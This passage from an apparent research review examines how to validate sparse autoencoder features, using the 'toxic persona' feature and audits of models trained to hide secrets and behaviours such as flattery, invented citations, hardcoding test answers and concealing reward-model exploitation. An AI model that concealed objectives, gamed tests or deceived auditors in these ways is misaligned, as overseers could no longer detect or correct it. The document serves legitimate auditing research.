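The intervention copies A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 into B, which changes B's output to match A's but leaves the third entry unchanged. A feature with this direction would distinguish the inputs and control the output, so it would appear to pass both kinds of test even though it plays no part in how the model normally produces the answer.

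Testing the direction's two entries separately would expose the problem, because changing the first has no effect and the second never varies unless someone intervenes. In a fine-tuned model, researchers can also add the direction at the same strength, and on the same tokens, as fine-tuning did. If the behaviour appears only at a much higher strength, the steering result is weak evidence about what fine-tuning did.

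Successful steering doesn't prove that a feature's label is correct. Ma and colleagues point out that strengthening a feature that detects the word "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often and change its style, even if the feature doesn't represent reasoning. An ablation that leaves the behaviour unchanged is also inconclusive, because the model may have another way to produce that behaviour.

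### Random features and simple directions

Researchers should repeat each intervention with random features that are active on the same text and change the activation by a similar amount.

Label scores need a control too. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe experiments in which dictionaries trained on models with random weights sometimes received interpretability scores similar to those of dictionaries trained on real models. The scores can therefore reflect structure that was present before the model learned anything.

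A more demanding test compares the feature with a direction that needs no dictionary, such as the refusal direction, which is a difference between two average activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. A difference between averages scored 84.5 on a measure combining language and relevance, while a direction built from dictionary features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap.

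If a simple direction controls the behaviour just as well, the feature's steering effect is weak evidence that the dictionary has isolated the model's own unit of computation. The feature can still be a useful clue to what the behaviour involves.

### Reading a feature from the weights

All the tests based on activations depend on the choice of text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid this by comparing a feature with the model's own weights. For feature i and token v, they calculate two scores:

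input score = eᵢ · E(v)

output score = norm(dᵢ) · U(v)

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, E(v) is the vector the model uses to represent token v as input, and U(v) is the vector it uses to predict v as output. The function "norm" is the scaling the model applies before its output layer. A high input score suggests that the token activates the feature, and a high output score suggests that the feature makes the model more likely to write the token.

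Liu and Deng counted a feature as coherent if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. By output score, an average of about a quarter of the features in each layer of the Gemma 2 models passed. This share depends on cutoffs they set using one layer of each model, so it isn't an absolute measure of how many features have a meaning.

A further experiment removed coherent features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect on the model's score for each feature's top token. The control was to remove other features that fired at the same position and contributed vectors of similar length. Removing the coherent feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

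This method can identify a label that describes where a feature activates but not how it affects the output. However, it isn't well suited to comparing checkpoints. If fine-tuning leaves the input and output layers unchanged, both scores are identical for the two models, even if the layers in between now use the feature differently. The scores are also of little use for features that affect later computation without favouring particular tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers had coherent output scores, compared with more than half in the last layer.

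### The evidence for "toxic persona"

OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature, which had the strongest steering effect in the study of emergent misalignment, has an unusually well-supported label. Wang and colleagues present five kinds of evidence, each of which makes some other interpretation less likely:

| Evidence | Result | Interpretation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text, base model | Fires most on toxic speech by morally questionable characters | An arbitrary direction with no consistent pattern |
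| Chat conversations, original GPT-4o | Fires most on jailbreaks and offensive passages | A pattern found only in pretraining text |
| Detailed test on jailbreaks | Fires most on those that ask for a transgressive character | A general detector of jailbreaks |
| Steering the original GPT-4o | Replies in the style of a comically evil character | A feature that only recognises such text |
| Output scores from the weights | Closest to words about killing, attacks and executions | A pattern created by the choice of passages |

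In the most discriminating test, Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had a model identify the jailbreaks that asked for a transgressive character. The feature's highest activation on a prompt separated these jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. A feature for harmful requests in general would have separated the two kinds of jailbreak much less well.

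Steering GPT-4o with the "toxic persona" feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less factually accurate, so the feature probably doesn't represent bad answers of every kind. Steering with the sarcasm and satire feature, by contrast, did increase factual errors. The strongest activations of "toxic persona" often weren't on the most offensive words in a passage, so it also seems unlikely that the feature simply detects offensive words.

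A broader meaning, such as hostility or violence, is harder to rule out because the output scores fit it at least as well as they fit a character. The main evidence for a character comes from the jailbreak test and the style of the steered replies. Some reasoning models that OpenAI rewarded for bad answers also described themselves as having a "bad boy persona". This supports the idea that misaligned models adopt a character, but it isn't direct evidence about a feature in GPT-4o.

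All five kinds of evidence come from the base model or the original GPT-4o, so none directly tests the label in a misaligned model. The evidence from misaligned models is that the feature's activation rises with misalignment and that subtracting its direction reduces the misbehaviour. Retraining a misaligned model on correct code or health advice removed almost all of the misalignment and made the feature less active, though with health advice its activation didn't return to its original level.

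These results make it likely that the feature still has a related meaning after fine-tuning. But the researchers subtracted the same amount from every token, whether or not the feature was active there, so they didn't ablate the feature's own contribution. A more direct test would sample the misaligned model's replies at every level of the feature's activation and have a judge predict those activations from the feature's label. It would also run the original GPT-4o on the same replies.

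## Tests on models with known hidden behaviours

In the studies of "toxic persona", Delta-Crosscoder and sleeper agents, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In an auditing test, by contrast, one group trains a model to keep a secret or show a hidden behaviour, and an investigator, who can be a person or another language model, tries to find it without being told what it is, both with and without a particular tool.

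### Secret words

The Taboo models are a simple case. Cywiński and colleagues picked the 20 secret words from a list of common English nouns, and each word was a single token. They used a Gemma Scope sparse autoencoder that Google had trained on general text, at layer 32 of the base Gemma 2 9B model. Its training involved neither the chat model nor the Taboo copies.

Each copy answered ten requests for a hint. For every reply, the researchers averaged each feature's strength over the tokens and kept the one or five strongest features. They didn't subtract the original model's averages. They had matched each secret word to a feature by hand (two for "dance"), and counted a search as successful if a matching feature was on the list. The score therefore measures whether the right feature ranked near the top, not whether someone reading the feature labels would have recognised the secret.

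| Method | Copies whose word it found in at least one of ten attempts | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Making the model complete a phrase such as "My secret word is", after three hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 16.5% |
| Dictionary, top feature | 35% | 12% |
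| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 35% |
| Dictionary, top five features | 55% | 35% |

Simply reading the Taboo model's hints worked best. The researchers doubt that this result would carry over to a model that conceals an objective, since a Taboo model is meant to give hints.

For nine of the 20 copies, the right feature never reached the top five in any reply. The dictionary had a feature for every word, so either the right feature fired too weakly or stronger, more general features ranked above it. The second problem probably explains many of the failures, because extending the list from one feature to five nearly tripled the share of successful attempts.

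### A better ranking and harder secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, changed the ranking to favour rare features. If āᵢ is the average strength of feature i on the chosen tokens, and pᵢ is the share of ordinary tokens on which it fires, then:

score of feature i = āᵢ log(1/pᵢ)

A feature with an average strength of 4 that fires on half of all tokens scores about 2.8. A feature with an average strength of 1 that fires on one token in 1,000 scores 6.9 and ranks higher.

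The study covered three kinds of secret. It used Taboo models again, with three secret words. Another model followed instructions written in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters, but refused to decode them. A third kind answered as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. The Taboo and gender models were versions of Gemma 2 9B, read with Gemma Scope dictionaries. The Base64 model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, read with a dictionary that the company Goodfire published for the original chat model. The study doesn't specify what text Goodfire trained that dictionary on.

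The investigator was a smaller language model given one prompt and reply, along with either descriptions of the top features or the tokens closest to those features' decoder directions. For the encoded instruction, the table shows how similar the best of five guesses was to the real instruction, out of 100. The other columns show the percentage of correct guesses. Chance for gender is 50%.

| Information given to the investigator | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
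|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| With feature descriptions | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 |
| With features' closest tokens | 84.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 |
| With logit lens tokens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| With tokens closest to the activation itself | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 |

As a control, the researchers took feature descriptions from the model before fine-tuning. The scores were 19.0, 6.0 and 50.0, no better than with the prompt and reply alone, so the useful information came from the fine-tuned models' activations.

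Cywiński and colleagues conclude that tokens are generally more useful than descriptions, but in their gender results, descriptions scored 85.4% and tokens 57.6%. The best format seems to depend on the secret, since a list of tokens suits a single word, while a description can express something broader.

The gender result also depended on a hint, because the investigator working with features first discarded every feature unrelated to gender. The logit lens test had no such step, so the comparison may favour the dictionary. The researchers also chose where to read the activations, such as at first-person pronouns for gender and at the encoded text for instructions. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret to expect couldn't make these choices.

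The prompts mattered just as much. When they demanded the secret word instead of a hint, the success rate with features' tokens fell from 84.7% to 2.9%. A model can refuse without representing the word internally, so the word's feature may not activate. On the same kind of prompt, the two best methods that needed only the models' text output were starting the model's reply for it and having the model write the user's next message. Both scored above 95 for gender and encoded instructions, but neither found more than about 7% of the secret words.

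In an earlier draft, activation-based methods looked unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material to the training data for the word and gender models. This change fits Minder and colleagues' finding that purely narrow training leaves unusually clear traces.

### A hidden objective

Human teams faced a harder problem in Anthropic's blind audit, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and was then trained to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams detected the hidden objective.

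That result doesn't show how much the features contributed, because the teams could use other kinds of evidence. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game, and both interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. Some of the training data were invented documents that described the reward models' flaws, so anyone who searched for the right topic could read about them directly. A feature might still help by suggesting what to search for.

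To measure what features add, experimenters could give different investigators neither tool, only the features, only the data search, or both. Suppose the success rates were 10% with neither, 40% with the features, 60% with the search, and 65% with both. The features would then add only five points for investigators who already had the search. An outside auditor without the training data couldn't run the search, so the 40% would be the relevant figure for them.

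In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend compared three checkpoints of a replication of the model on Llama 3.3 70B, using 3,573 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply conceals the behaviour and the other confesses it. The table gives the difference in average strength between concealing and confessing replies for three features.

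| Feature | After documents about the flaws | After training to exploit them | After training to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Stock self-description | −0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Strongly training-induced feature | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |

The two deflection features distinguished the replies only after the stage that taught the model to deflect. An auditor might be able to use them to detect that the model is avoiding a question, but not to find out what it is hiding. Hoffend knew which replies were which, so this wasn't a blind search. Hoffend also averaged the activations over each reply before passing them through the autoencoder, which could distort the resulting feature activations.

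### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour to some models with 40,000 documents that describe it and to others with 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

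The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being tested, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of tool and tested model 16 times.

The dictionary was again Goodfire's, trained on the original Llama 3.3 70B chat model. Its training text wasn't named. To produce the tool's output, the researchers ran each fine-tuned model on 50 general prompts and took the 50 strongest features on every token. A language model then removed features that concerned only syntax, along with all tokens whose features had no common theme. The tool didn't subtract the original model's activations, so a feature could appear in the output even if fine-tuning hadn't changed it. Removing tokens without a common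 theme could also discard a token's only relevant feature.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools, which generated many varied prompts and collected the model's responses. The dictionary gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. Averaged over all five tools that use internal activations, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing. On the models with the stronger training, success fell by about four percentage points.

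The dictionary helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the dictionary. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. However, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, the models that describe activations in words, and in 15 with two of the prompt-generating tools. The dictionary's result may also be optimistic, because the researchers had used this behaviour, with the same type of training, when they tuned the dictionary tool's filters.

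The agent also missed useful evidence. One model secretly wrote code that output the expected test answers without solving the problem. The dictionary returned a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never looked for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the agent had to find relevant features in long lists without knowing what to look for. Anthropic describes the same difficulty in its audits, where even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations or more, many about syntax or wording.

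The project also produced an accidental test. Some models sometimes continued past the end of their own reply and invented a message from the user. The researchers discovered this through the models' outputs, not their features, when a language model scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behaviour. They traced it to user messages included in the training targets by mistake, then corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

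AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues included two harmless models in a smaller test (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). A person working with an auditing agent found all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model, but the saboteurs weren't trained to hide. A test of dictionaries also needs harmless models as controls, because almost any long list of features will contain something that looks suspicious.

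### Why some secrets are easier to find

A generic dictionary is well suited to finding a secret word, because a common word probably already has a feature and the model needs to represent the word to write a hint. Features can also reveal a theme, such as AI regulation. Training on documents about a behaviour may make this easier by keeping the subject active even on unrelated prompts, which could explain why tools that use activations helped more on the AuditBench models trained this way.

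Many hidden behaviours are new associations between familiar concepts. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats other users normally. The dictionary may have features for both Anthropic and praise, but none for the rule that connects them. None of the tools based on activations helped the agent find this behaviour. With a tool that made the model write user messages, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had taught the behaviour. This tool worked because the model wrote messages from made-up users who said they worked at Anthropic.

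In an invented version, ten of 1,000 test prompts come from Anthropic researchers. The "praise" feature has an average strength of 0.5 on all prompts in the original model. In the fine-tuned model, it rises to 2.5 on those ten prompts and stays at 0.5 on the rest. Its overall average increases by just 0.02, so it would probably rank low. Comparing the two groups of prompts makes the change obvious:

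(2.5 − 0.5) − (0.5 − 0.5) = 2

But the investigator has to think of dividing the prompts this way. Testing every pair of features would be hard, because even a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. Fine-tuning could also create the association in a layer after the one the dictionary is applied to, in which case the features wouldn't change until the model began to write its reply.

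### Finding out why a search failed

The method can miss a secret because the dictionary has no suitable feature, the feature ranked too low, or its label was wrong. The success rate alone doesn't show which of these happened, but the experimenters can find out because they know the secret.

To test whether a missed behaviour reflects a gap in the autoencoder's features, researchers would start with prompts that bring out the behaviour and similar prompts that don't, and train a linear probe on the fine-tuned model's activations to tell the two sets apart. If the probe fails on new prompts, the miss is weak evidence of a gap, because that layer may not hold the information in a form a feature could capture. If the probe succeeds, they would use some of the prompts to choose the best feature or small group of features, and test it on the rest. A result far below the probe's would suggest a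 gap. If a feature does well, its position in the original list shows whether the investigator had a fair chance of noticing it.

They could then give new investigators improved versions of the list:

| Change to the list | Likely cause if success rises |
|---|---|
| Move the best existing feature to the top, with its old label | Poor ranking |
| Also rewrite its label using text from the fine-tuned model | Wrong label |
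| Add a new feature trained on examples of the behaviour | Gap in the dictionary |

Suppose the investigator succeeds in one of 16 runs with the original list, in two after the feature moves to the top, and in 11 after it gets a new label. Then the old label was the main problem. Whoever writes the new labels must not know the secret, or the labels could reveal it. As a control, other investigators should get a list with an irrelevant feature at the top. If even a well-labelled new feature doesn't help, the investigator may be failing to use the evidence, as with the model that cheated on coding tests.

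The existing studies answer only some of these questions. In the first Taboo study, the researchers matched features to words by hand, which ruled out gaps in the dictionary. For encoded instructions, Cywiński and colleagues warn that a missing feature would leave the result incomplete and that some labels were too broad, but they didn't measure how often either problem occurred. Sheshadri and colleagues had a judge who knew the hidden behaviour assess whether each tool's output pointed to it. This helps distinguish weak evidence from good evidence used poorly, but it can't show whether a gap, the ranking or the labels made the dictionary's output uninformative.
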